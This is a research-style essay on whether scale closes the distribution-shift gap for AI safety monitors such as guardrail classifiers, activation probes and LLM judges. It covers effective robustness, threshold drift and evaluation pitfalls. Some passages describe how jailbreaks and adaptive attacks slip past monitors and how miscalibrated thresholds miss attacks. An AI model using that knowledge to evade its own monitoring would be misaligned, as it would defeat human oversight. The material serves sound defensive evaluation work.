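# Does scale close the distribution-shift gap for learned safety monitors?

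## What are learned safety monitors, and what shifts do they face?

A learned safety monitor is a machine-learning system that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions for harm or deception. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs) to the public use monitors because the models' training to refuse dangerous requests often fails against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around it. A monitor can block a request before the model answers, stop an answer partway through, or pass a suspicious exchange to a slower, more careful check. Researchers also use monitors to count how often attacks succeed and to look for signs that an AI agent is pursuing something its user did not ask for.

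Developers train a monitor on examples and usually test it on more examples of the same kind. Once deployed, it has to handle requests, attacks and AI models that those examples did not include. Larger models and larger training sets have improved many machine-learning systems. Whether they also make monitors more dependable on unfamiliar data depends on the kind of monitor, what has changed in the data, and what was scaled up.

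### Three kinds of monitor

A guardrail classifier is a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to label text as safe or unsafe. It reads a user's prompt, the monitored model's response, or both, inserted into a template. The template in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) contains a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge only the last message, with "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) turns the verdict into a confidence score, using the probability of the classifier's first output token (a word or part of a word), and an administrator then chooses how sensitive the system should be.

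Language models write or label much of the training data for these classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and restricted content and had an LLM write matching prompts and responses. They then multiplied these by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2025) trained classifiers with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on more than 1.19 million samples. Larger Qwen models voted on labels for the samples that had none. Such a classifier is a second language model running beside the first, which adds computation. Sharma and colleagues measured an increase of 23.7%.

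A probe is far smaller and takes a language model's activations as input instead of text. These are the long lists of numbers, one per token, that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. A simple linear probe averages one layer's activations over the prompt into a single list *h* and computes a score, *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*. Training finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate labelled harmful prompts from harmless ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, used 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmful.

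A probe adds very little computation because it reuses activations the watched model has already computed. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) puts the added computation at about 0.1% of the watched model's own, compared with 0.6% to 25% for separate classifiers of four sizes. The probe figure is only illustrative, since the true one depends on confidential details of the model. However, the operator needs access to the watched model's internals, and the probe depends on that model's activations.

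An LLM judge is a language model that grades a text according to instructions. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), one judge receives a policy, the request and the response, and returns a one-sentence reason and a whole-number score from 0 to 5, where 5 is a clear refusal, 1 is step-by-step help with something harmful and 0 is an invalid response. A judge may need no training of its own, but some developers fine-tune theirs, which leaves little difference between a judge and a guardrail classifier. For example, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) includes Llama Guard 3 among the judges it compares with human labels, while the Qwen Team lists it as a guardrail model. Judges can be the most expensive choice. A judge as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of an exchange, whereas a probe can run at less than a ten-thousandth of an LLM's cost (Kramár,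 Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

Developers often run monitors in a cascade, starting with those that need the least computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which a probe screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a fine-tuned classifier. The system used about one fortieth of the computation of a single classifier reading every exchange.

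### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as a monitor's training data, though the test cases themselves stay out of training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a source that differs. The labels are relative: a set of prompts that is ID for one monitor can be OOD for another. The distribution-shift gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, so a monitor that scores 95% on familiar data and 80% on unfamiliar data has a gap of 15 percentage points. (Effective robustness, a stricter measure, also asks what OOD accuracy one should have expected from the ID score.)

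Sources can differ in topic, wording, layout and length. Some topics are harder for a monitor than others; subtle propaganda is probably harder to recognise than explicit violence. Wording or layout may change when an application pastes retrieved documents into the conversation. Length matters because a short dangerous passage gets lost in the average of a long prompt, which is how Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain why a probe averaging over all tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested.

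A shift in language can also cause monitors to miss harmful prompts. The guardrail classifier WildGuard let through 80% of the 315 Bengali jailbreak prompts tested in *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), compared with 2% of prompts with a machine-optimised suffix. The two sets differ in more than language, so not all of the difference is due to Bengali.

New types of attack deliberately change the input. An attacker may scatter a forbidden question through a code file and ask the model to reassemble it, or have the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. A monitor that has learned what harmful requests normally look like may not recognize either.

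The monitored model can also change. A monitor that reads text then sees answers in a new style. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reported that guardrail classifiers were not robust to responses from different LLMs. The change is more fundamental for a probe, because the same prompt now produces different activations.

A change in the definition of harm is a different kind of shift, because the correct label can change while the text stays the same. The Qwen Team's classifiers have a middle label, "controversial", which the user can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On Aegis, a public benchmark of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 score (explained below, here multiplied by 100) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, another public benchmark, it does better in loose mode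 (81.3) than in strict mode (68.8). Some apparent failures to generalise are therefore disagreements between the people who labelled the data. *LPG* (2026) describes policy-aware guardrails, which address this by taking the rules as part of the input, so that a new policy requires no retraining.

In practice, several shifts occur together. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents. Its threshold raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from either of two models. With new request templates and new source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. Because both changed at once, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

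### Held-out and adaptive attacks

A held-out attack is a type of attack that developers keep out of training and use only for testing. The prompts exist before the test begins, so every monitor can face the same ones and accuracy on them is easy to interpret. In an adaptive attack, someone tries variations against a particular monitor until one gets through. The test data then depend on the monitor, because a stronger monitor leads attackers to write harder prompts. Researchers tend to report the results of these tests as hours of effort or number of successful breaks.

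Sharma and colleagues ran both kinds of test, on different versions of their classifiers. In an automated test, the guarded model refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. They also invited 405 people to look for a single jailbreak that would work across ten forbidden questions, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. They estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task.

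Adaptation can also be unintended. The "best-of-N" attack produces many responses to slightly altered prompts and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. It therefore keeps harmless responses that the judge mistakenly rates as harmful, along with responses that really are harmful.

Good results on held-out attacks are weak evidence that a monitor will catch adaptive ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own probe results, because the people who wrote their test attacks were attacking other models and did not know about the probes.

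### Scores, thresholds and what a test measures

Most monitors give each case a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a monitor flags every prompt that scores 5 or above. It gives five harmful prompts the scores 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and ten harmless prompts the scores 5, 4, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5. It catches four of the five harmful prompts, so its recall, or true-positive rate, is 80%. It flags one of the ten harmless prompts, so its false-positive rate is 10%. Thirteen of its fifteen decisions are right, so its accuracy is 87%. Papers on guardrail classifiers often report F1 instead, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct. In this example recall and precision are both 80%, so F1 is 0.80.

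AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. The five harmful and ten harmless prompts in the example form 50 pairs. The four highest-scoring harmful prompts each score above all ten harmless ones, and the fifth scores above eight, so AUROC is 48/50, or 0.96.

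Now let a shift in the data move every score by the same amount while the threshold stays at 5.

| | Familiar data | All scores rise by 3 | All scores fall by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The order of the cases never changes, so AUROC doesn't either. But false alarms triple in one column, while the monitor misses most of the harm in the other. Accuracy drops equally in both, so it doesn't distinguish the two failures.

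Shire and Kim observed both failures in real probes. They set thresholds for 1% false positives, then kept those thresholds fixed when they updated the watched model. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, with AUROC almost unchanged at about 0.97.

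A change in the harmless traffic has a similar effect. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set a linear probe's threshold for 5% false positives on curated instructions. On prompts from real users, the false positive rate was between 12.4% and 19.8%, depending on the monitored model. Resetting the threshold on real-user prompts brought false positives back to roughly the intended level, but average recall over twelve families of jailbreak fell from 76.5–95.4% to 40.3–70.5%, because much of the apparent detection had come from a threshold that was too low for the traffic.

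A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss nearly every attack. Another detector in the same study, which compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and harmful prompts, had an AUROC of 0.918 on one family of suffix attacks against Llama-3 but caught only 0.2% of them. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but almost all scored below the threshold. On Llama-2, lowering the threshold raised recall for this family from 11.4% to 100% while the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because most of the attack scores were just below the original threshold.

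The make-up of the test set matters as much as the choice of measure. Many attack benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the same as recall. The monitor in the example would score 80%, and one that flagged everything would score 100%. Live traffic is mostly harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, then among 10,000 prompts the example monitor catches eight of the ten harmful ones and raises 999 false alarms, while a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Operators therefore need very strict thresholds (the cascade of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic), and recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate is usually more informative than accuracy.

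### What "scale" refers to

"Scale" can mean at least six different quantities. The most obvious is the size of the monitor, such as the step from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in the Qwen Team's classifiers. Probes also vary in size, from a single list of weights to a small neural network that combines many layers and tokens. Scale can also mean the size of the watched model. A tiny probe on a very large model reads that model's activations and may benefit from them, whereas a monitor that reads text has access only to what the model writes.

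A training set can grow by gaining more examples or more kinds of examples. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) assembles 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether they contain a knowing falsehood, from 28 families of examples. It varies the amount of training data from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, drawing on all 28 families at every size. The experiment therefore measures the effect of more examples with variety held roughly constant, and does not test the effect of adding new families.

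A monitor's size is hard to separate from its pretraining data, the general text a language model learns from before anyone trains it as a monitor. Each of the smaller classifiers of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues was pretrained on an amount of data proportional to its number of parameters, so those that differ in size also differ in amount of pretraining data.

Lastly, a monitor can use more computation on each case, for example by reasoning step by step before giving its verdict, as GuardReasoner does. When GuardReasoner screened prompts, an average of 13.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 23.7% with no guardrail. This was the lowest rate among the guardrails that Wang and colleagues compared, but GuardReasoner also used the most memory and had one of the longest delays.

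## How would we know that scale had closed the gap?

Suppose a developer replaces a small monitor with a larger one, and accuracy on unfamiliar attacks rises from 68.5% to 93.7%. Accuracy on familiar data has probably risen too, because larger models tend to do better on both. We might expect the same gain on unfamiliar attacks from any monitor that had improved as much on familiar data. To tell whether scale contributed anything more, we need to know what accuracy on unfamiliar attacks usually accompanies a given accuracy on familiar data.

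Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure of this extra accuracy, called effective robustness, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They developed it for image classifiers, but it requires only two accuracies per model, so it can also be applied to monitors.

### Fitting the baseline line

The calculation starts with a set of baseline models that lack the feature being tested. Taori and colleagues used 78 classifiers trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs, with no special steps to make them robust. A test of model size should use smaller monitors as the baseline, because including the large ones would pull the line towards them and hide part of any advantage. The baseline models should also cover a wide range of ID accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for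 Models with Different Training Data*, achieved this by training models on different fractions of the available data.

The next step is to run every model on the same ID and OOD test sets and convert both accuracies to the probit scale. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below *z*, and the probit, Φ⁻¹, converts a share back to *z*. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3. On this scale, an improvement from 97.7% to 99.9% is as large as one from 50% to 84.1%.

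The conversion helps because accuracy is bounded, and a sloping line on ordinary axes eventually passes 0% or 100%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) rescales both axes for this reason. The conversion often improves the fit as well. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared fits for 66 ImageNet classifiers on the original test set and a newly collected one. An ordinary straight line missed by up to 4.4 percentage points, while a probit line missed by at most 1. However, a line made of two straight pieces fitted almost as well as the probit line, so the good fit does not show that accuracies follow a probit curve.

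Taori and colleagues used the logit, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which also stretches values near 0 and 1. The choice of scale matters most near the ends of the range. For example, if a line of slope 1 on each scale passes through 95% ID and 80.1% OOD accuracy, then at 99% ID accuracy the probit line predicts 93.7% OOD accuracy and the logit line predicts 95.4%. At such high accuracy, an effective robustness of one or two points may be due only to the choice of scale.

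The last step is to fit a straight line to the converted accuracies. If its slope is *u* and its intercept is *v*, the predicted OOD accuracy of a model with ID accuracy *x* is

β(*x*) = Φ(*u* · Φ⁻¹(*x*) + *v*)

and the measure itself is

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

The subtraction uses ordinary accuracies, so the result is in percentage points. It is positive for a model above the line and negative for one below it.

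### A worked example

On a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.8, an ID accuracy of 90% corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 68.5%, because the probit of 90% is 1.28 and Φ(1.28 − 0.8) is about 0.685. The table gives results for three monitors on this line and three off it.

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap (points) | OOD accuracy predicted by the line | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
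| 90% | 68.5% | 21.5 | 68.5% | 0 |
| 95% | 80.1% | 14.9 | 80.1% | 0 |
| 99% | 93.7% | 5.3 | 93.7% | 0 |
| 95% | 88.0% | 7.0 | 80.1% | +7.9 |
| 99% | 91.0% | 8.0 | 93.7% | −2.7 |
| 80% | 65.0% | 15.0 | 51.7% | +13.3 |

Moving along the line from 90% to 99% in-distribution accuracy cuts the gap from 21.5 points to about 5 because both accuracies are approaching 100%. It adds no effective robustness.

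Real classifiers can behave in almost exactly this way. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, following the original procedure as closely as possible. An old-fashioned classifier fell from 85.6% on the original test set to 73.1% on the new one, a gap of 12.5 points. The best classifier fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, a gap of 2.9 points. On the probit scale, both lost about 0.45. A decade of progress had removed three quarters of the gap in percentage points, and a single line with a slope of about 1 on the probit scale accounts for nearly all of that reduction.

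By contrast, the monitor with 95% ID and 88% OOD accuracy has 7.9 points of effective robustness. It would need 14.9 points to reach 95% OOD accuracy and close the gap completely, so it has closed a little over half of it.

### Higher accuracy, a smaller gap and a point above the line

A study might report any of three results as evidence that scale helps with unfamiliar data, each useful for a different decision: higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, a smaller gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, or OOD accuracy higher than in-distribution accuracy would predict.

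When choosing between finished monitors, OOD accuracy matters most, provided that the test resembles the data the monitor will receive in use. In the table, the monitor with 99% in-distribution accuracy and 93.7% OOD accuracy has no effective robustness, but it makes about half as many mistakes on OOD data as the monitor with 95% and 88%. If both cost the same to run, the first is the better choice.

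The size of the gap indicates how far an operator can rely on a validation score. If the gap has been small on several kinds of unfamiliar data, the validation score is a reasonable guide to performance on other unfamiliar data. But a small gap doesn't make a monitor good, since one that guesses at random scores about 50% on any balanced test set and so has no gap.

Effective robustness is most useful to someone deciding how to build the next monitor. If large monitors lie on the line, other ways of raising ID accuracy, such as cleaner labels, should help just as much with unfamiliar data and may cost less. If large monitors lie above it, size has a benefit that ID tests don't measure, and a developer who chose by ID score alone would undervalue size.

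Effective robustness can be misleading on its own, though. The monitor at 80% and 65% has the highest effective robustness in the table but the lowest OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern in real classifiers trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to an image. These classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test using neighbouring video frames. Yet among classifiers with one common architecture, ResNet-50, the training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. They therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy when an intervention is applied to a given model, and say that a useful intervention should improve both effective and relative robustness.

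The term "effective robustness" can also cause confusion, because *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) uses it for OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. That ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.95 along the example line, where effective robustness in the original sense is zero throughout. The two definitions also disagreed in Ponnock's experiments on image classifiers, where the ratio rose with longer training while the residual from a fitted line fell.

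### Why the test is harder to run on monitors

The first difficulty is that monitors often score close to 100% on familiar data. The ImageNet classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested had accuracies from 21% to 83%, a range wide enough to fit a line. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), by contrast, probes consistently scored above 98% on familiar data. When the accuracies on familiar data are that close together, lines with very different slopes fit about equally well.

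The probit scale then magnifies small differences between scores near 100%. In *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), some pairs of leading AI models differed by only one correct answer, with both models scoring at least 171 out of 180. On the probit scale, one more correct answer raises a score of 171 by 0.06 and a score of 178 by 0.25. A perfect score cannot be plotted because the probit of 100% is infinite.

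Uncertainty in the ID score also matters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual standard error formula gives zero for a perfect score, however small the test. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson score interval, which remain sensible in small tests. For a monitor that gets 198 of 200 cases right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 96.4% to 99.7%. On the example line, those endpoints correspond to predicted OOD accuracies of 84% and 98%, so an effective robustness of several points in either direction could be due to chance in the ID test alone. Larger test sets reduce this problem, and including deliberately undertrained baseline monitors spreads out the points used to fit the line.

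Testing only a few monitors is a separate source of uncertainty. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares rankings of fifteen models and puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) requires two benchmarks to share more than 100 models, to keep the standard error below about 0.1.

With few baseline monitors, it is also hard to tell whether a new one is really above the line. Suppose five baseline monitors have ID accuracies of 90%, 92%, 94%, 95% and 96%, and scatter around the example line with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the probit scale (about 3 points at 80% accuracy). For a new, ordinary monitor with 95% ID accuracy, the 95% prediction interval for OOD accuracy is then 69% to 89%. The monitor that reached 88% falls inside that range, so its 7.9 points above the line could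 be due to chance. With fifty baseline monitors spread over the same five levels, the range narrows to 74–85%, and 88% falls outside it.

Predictions are even less certain beyond the baseline monitors' range, where the largest monitors are likely to be. At 99% ID accuracy, the OOD accuracy predicted from the five baseline monitors ranges from 78% to 99%. Some studies apply a looser standard. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) counts an improvement as significant if it puts a model at least one standard deviation above the line and raises its OOD accuracy. If the scatter around the line is roughly normal, about one ordinary model in six would meet the first condition by chance.

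A change in the mix of harmful and harmless cases can also make one monitor look more robust than another. Suppose two monitors both score 90% on a test set that is half harmful. One catches 98% of the harmful cases and passes 82% of the harmless ones, while the other catches 82% and passes 98%. On a second set that contains only harmful cases, no harder than before, the first scores 98% and the second 82%. The line predicts the same OOD accuracy for both because their ID accuracies are the same, so the 16-point difference appears as effective robustness, even though it may come entirely from where their developers set the threshold.

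Reporting the two classes separately avoids this. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) tests harmfulness probes on 100 harmless maths problems and 100 harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on the maths problems was fairly steady and high at every layer. Accuracy on the harmful requests dipped in the earliest and latest layers, where the probes classified too many of them as safe. A combined accuracy would have depended on how many of each the test included. A study that needs one number should keep the share of harmful cases the same in both test sets.

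Contamination occurs when test cases, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. When these come from the ID test set, the monitor's measured ID accuracy rises, which moves it to the right on the graph. For example, a monitor with true accuracies of 90% ID and 68.5% OOD lies exactly on the example line. If contamination raises its measured ID accuracy to 95%, the line predicts 80.1% OOD, so the monitor's effective robustness appears to be −11.6 points. If most of the baseline monitors are contaminated, the line itself is lower, which makes clean monitors look robust.

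Contamination of the OOD set can make a monitor appear to generalize better than it does, which could easily be mistaken for a benefit of scale. Taori and colleagues raise this possibility for classifiers trained on huge collections of social media images, which may include the kinds of drawings and other renditions that one OOD test was supposed to introduce for the first time. Similarly, the more of the web a language model is trained on, the more likely its training data is to include published jailbreaks.

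Developers can also overfit a test set without training on it, by repeatedly choosing whatever scores best. To test for this, Recht and colleagues checked whether later gains on the old test sets brought smaller and smaller gains on the new ones, and found no such decline. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one. This makes growing overfitting an unlikely explanation there, though it cannot rule out a loss that was the same for every classifier.

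Another problem is that monitors from different companies usually have different training data, so no single test set is ID for all of them. Shi and colleagues compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models generally appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, while the ImageNet models mostly did when the ID test came from YFCC. In both cases, the models less familiar with the ID test scored lower on it, so the line predicted lower OOD scores for them.

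Their solution is to include an ID test set for each source of training data and predict OOD accuracy from both scores, fitting a plane instead of a line. When they applied this to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture, the average effective robustness of the ImageNet models on one OOD test fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. This may be impossible for commercial monitors, since outsiders often don't know the training data.

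### Using recall or AUROC

The same procedure works with other measures. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) uses F1 scores on both axes. To use recall at a fixed false-positive rate, one sets each monitor's threshold to flag, say, 1% of the harmless ID cases, then measures its recall on the harmful ID cases.

There are two ways to measure OOD recall. Keeping the same threshold shows what would happen in deployment, but the OOD false-positive rate has to be reported too, since it may also have changed. Resetting the threshold to flag 1% of harmless OOD cases tests how well the monitor still separates harmful cases from harmless ones. In either case, one converts the ID and OOD recalls to the probit scale, fits the line to the baseline monitors, and subtracts the OOD recall it predicts from the actual OOD recall. This difference, in points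 of recall, is the monitor's effective robustness.

This removes the effect of the class mix, because recall depends only on the harmful cases and the false-positive rate only on the harmless ones. It requires a lot of harmless data, and more as the limit gets stricter. With 200 harmless prompts, a 1% limit allows only two false alarms, so the threshold would depend on a couple of unusual cases. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set their monitors to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, before comparing them. At that rate, 10,000 harmless conversations give only ten false alarms for setting the threshold.

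One can put AUROC through the same steps. To see how it compares with recall, suppose that harmless scores follow a standard normal distribution and that harmful scores follow the same curve moved up by *d*. Then

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

recall at false-positive rate α = Φ(*d* − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)).

On the probit scale, both measures are straight-line functions of *d*. If a shift in the data reduces *d* by the same amount for every monitor, plotting shifted scores against unshifted scores gives a line of slope 1 for either measure. Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, but the formulas show why the choice of measure matters. When *d* falls from 4 to 3, AUROC drops only from 0.998 to 0.983, while recall at 1% false positives drops from 95% to 75%. Recall therefore distinguishes good monitors much better. AUROC is more informative for weak ones. At *d* = 1, it is still 0.76, while recall is only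 9%.

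## Does ID accuracy predict OOD accuracy on standard benchmarks?

On many image benchmarks, in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy very closely. On others it is almost no help in predicting OOD accuracy, and on a few, some models gain ID accuracy while losing OOD accuracy. Text benchmarks show a mix of these patterns. For toxic comments, the task closest to safety monitoring, the published trends are hard to interpret because the test sets contain different shares of toxic text.

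### The line on image benchmarks

The main evidence for a linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models and ran more than 100,000 evaluations. Their models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. For each pair of ID and OOD test sets, they fitted a line to the models' accuracies on the probit scale. R² is the share of the variation in probit-scaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

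| Training data and shift | What changes | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | New images, same collection procedure | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | Same classes, images from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | New images, same collection procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
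| YCB-Objects (estimating an object's pose) | Different lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photos), pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy can drop under the shift even when R² is high. A standard network loses 8 to 9 percentage points between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, but the loss is predictable and the ranking of models hardly changes. Older theory only limited the gap between ID and OOD accuracy, using a measure of the distance between the two datasets.

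Miller and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the training images, and tested them on another reproduction of the dataset, CIFAR-10.2. Models trained on more data had higher accuracy on both test sets, but stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies (R² = 0.99). Changing model size or training length also moved models along this line. More data of the same kind improved OOD accuracy here without adding effective robustness.

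Miller and colleagues conjecture that a probit line predicts accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 to within one percentage point for any model trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 alone. They propose the same for ImageNet-V2 and FMoW.

R² depends on how widely the models' accuracies are spread, so it needs some care when applied to monitors. Suppose OOD accuracies on the probit scale have a standard deviation of 0.5 and R² is 0.995. The typical distance from the line is then about 0.035, or one percentage point at 80% accuracy. With the same scatter around the line, R² falls to about 0.89 for models whose predicted accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Monitors that all score close to 100% on in-distribution data would therefore show a weaker correlation even if their OOD accuracies fell just as close to the line.

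### Where the line breaks down

The clearest exception in the same study is Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images in which the OOD images come from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%, so the ID score alone was almost no help in predicting performance at the new hospital.

Miller and colleagues found that neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation. Strong data augmentation (altering the training images at random) reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it. They also suspected that images from the same hospital are so similar that the test set contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. When they imitated this by filling a CIFAR-10 test set with altered copies of a few images, OOD accuracy became more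 variable. The same could happen with jailbreak benchmarks that generate hundreds of prompts from a handful of templates.

Another exception is independent random noise. Adding it to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images gives an R² of only 0.44, while adding fog gives 0.990. Miller and colleagues' theory may explain the difference.

### A Gaussian explanation

Suppose there are two equally common classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and each case is a list *x* of *d* numbers. Within a class, *x* follows a normal distribution with mean *yμ* and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, with weights *θ*, and predicts the class from its sign.

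The classifier is right when *y*(*θ*·*x*) is positive. This quantity has mean *θ*·*μ* and standard deviation ‖*θ*‖σ, where ‖*θ*‖ is the length of *θ*, so

accuracy = Φ(*θ*·*μ* / (‖*θ*‖σ)).

The probit of accuracy is thus a signal-to-noise ratio. Now let the shift multiply the signal by α and the noise by γ, and also move the class means by an amount β in a random direction Δ of length 1. Substituting the new mean and noise gives

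Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (*θ*·Δ / ‖*θ*‖).

Without the last term, every linear classifier would lie exactly on a line with slope α/γ. The last term is usually small, with a typical size of β/(γσ√*d*), because in high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance from the line is at most (β/(γσ))√(2 ln(2/δ)/*d*).

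The simulation uses a *d* of 100,000 and a slope of 0.7, and the last term has a typical size of 0.05. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy should therefore have an OOD accuracy of about 87.5%, plus or minus a percentage point. Nearest-neighbour and random-forest classifiers followed the same line, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

This simple line passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, but many observed lines do not. An intercept can appear if a shift in the class means lowers every classifier's performance by about the same amount, which makes the last term constant.

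The explanation depends on the noise keeping its shape. Consider two classifiers that each use a single feature:

| | Signal | Noise | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, all noise × √2 | OOD accuracy, independent noise of 0.5 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 1.0 | 0.50 | 97.7% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Faint feature | 0.1 | 0.04 | 99.4% | 96.1% | 57.9% |

Multiplying all the noise by the same factor keeps both classifiers on one line and leaves their order unchanged. Adding the same amount of noise to each feature barely affects the strong feature but swamps the faint one, so the classifier with the better ID accuracy becomes far worse than the other. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ (the table of variances and covariances of the features), the probit of ID accuracy is *θ*·*μ* / √(*θ*ᵀΣ*θ*). Multiplying Σ by a constant rescales this ratio equally for every classifier, but adding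 equal, independent noise to each feature does not, unless Σ was already the same in every direction.

Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on real images. They replaced the independent pixel noise with noise that had the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that covariance matters. As they acknowledge, it doesn't let us predict which real shifts will produce a line. Prompts are also unlikely to follow two normal distributions.

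The theory also assumes that the shift is independent of the classifier. This is reasonable for held-out attacks but fails for adaptive ones, because an attacker who knows the weights can choose Δ to point directly against them. In one simulation, a shift of this kind with a length of 0.03, instead of 1, was enough to break the trend. By the formula above, this shift lowers the target's OOD probit by about 0.47, which would reduce a classifier's accuracy from 87.5% to about 75%.

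In-distribution performance may still predict out-of-distribution performance linearly if both are measured as resistance to attack. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results from OODRobustBench, a benchmark of adversarial robustness under shifts in both the data and the type of attack. Models' robustness dropped considerably after the shift, but their scores before and after it had a strong linear correlation. For monitors, recall on familiar attacks might therefore predict recall on new ones better than accuracy on ordinary harmful prompts does.

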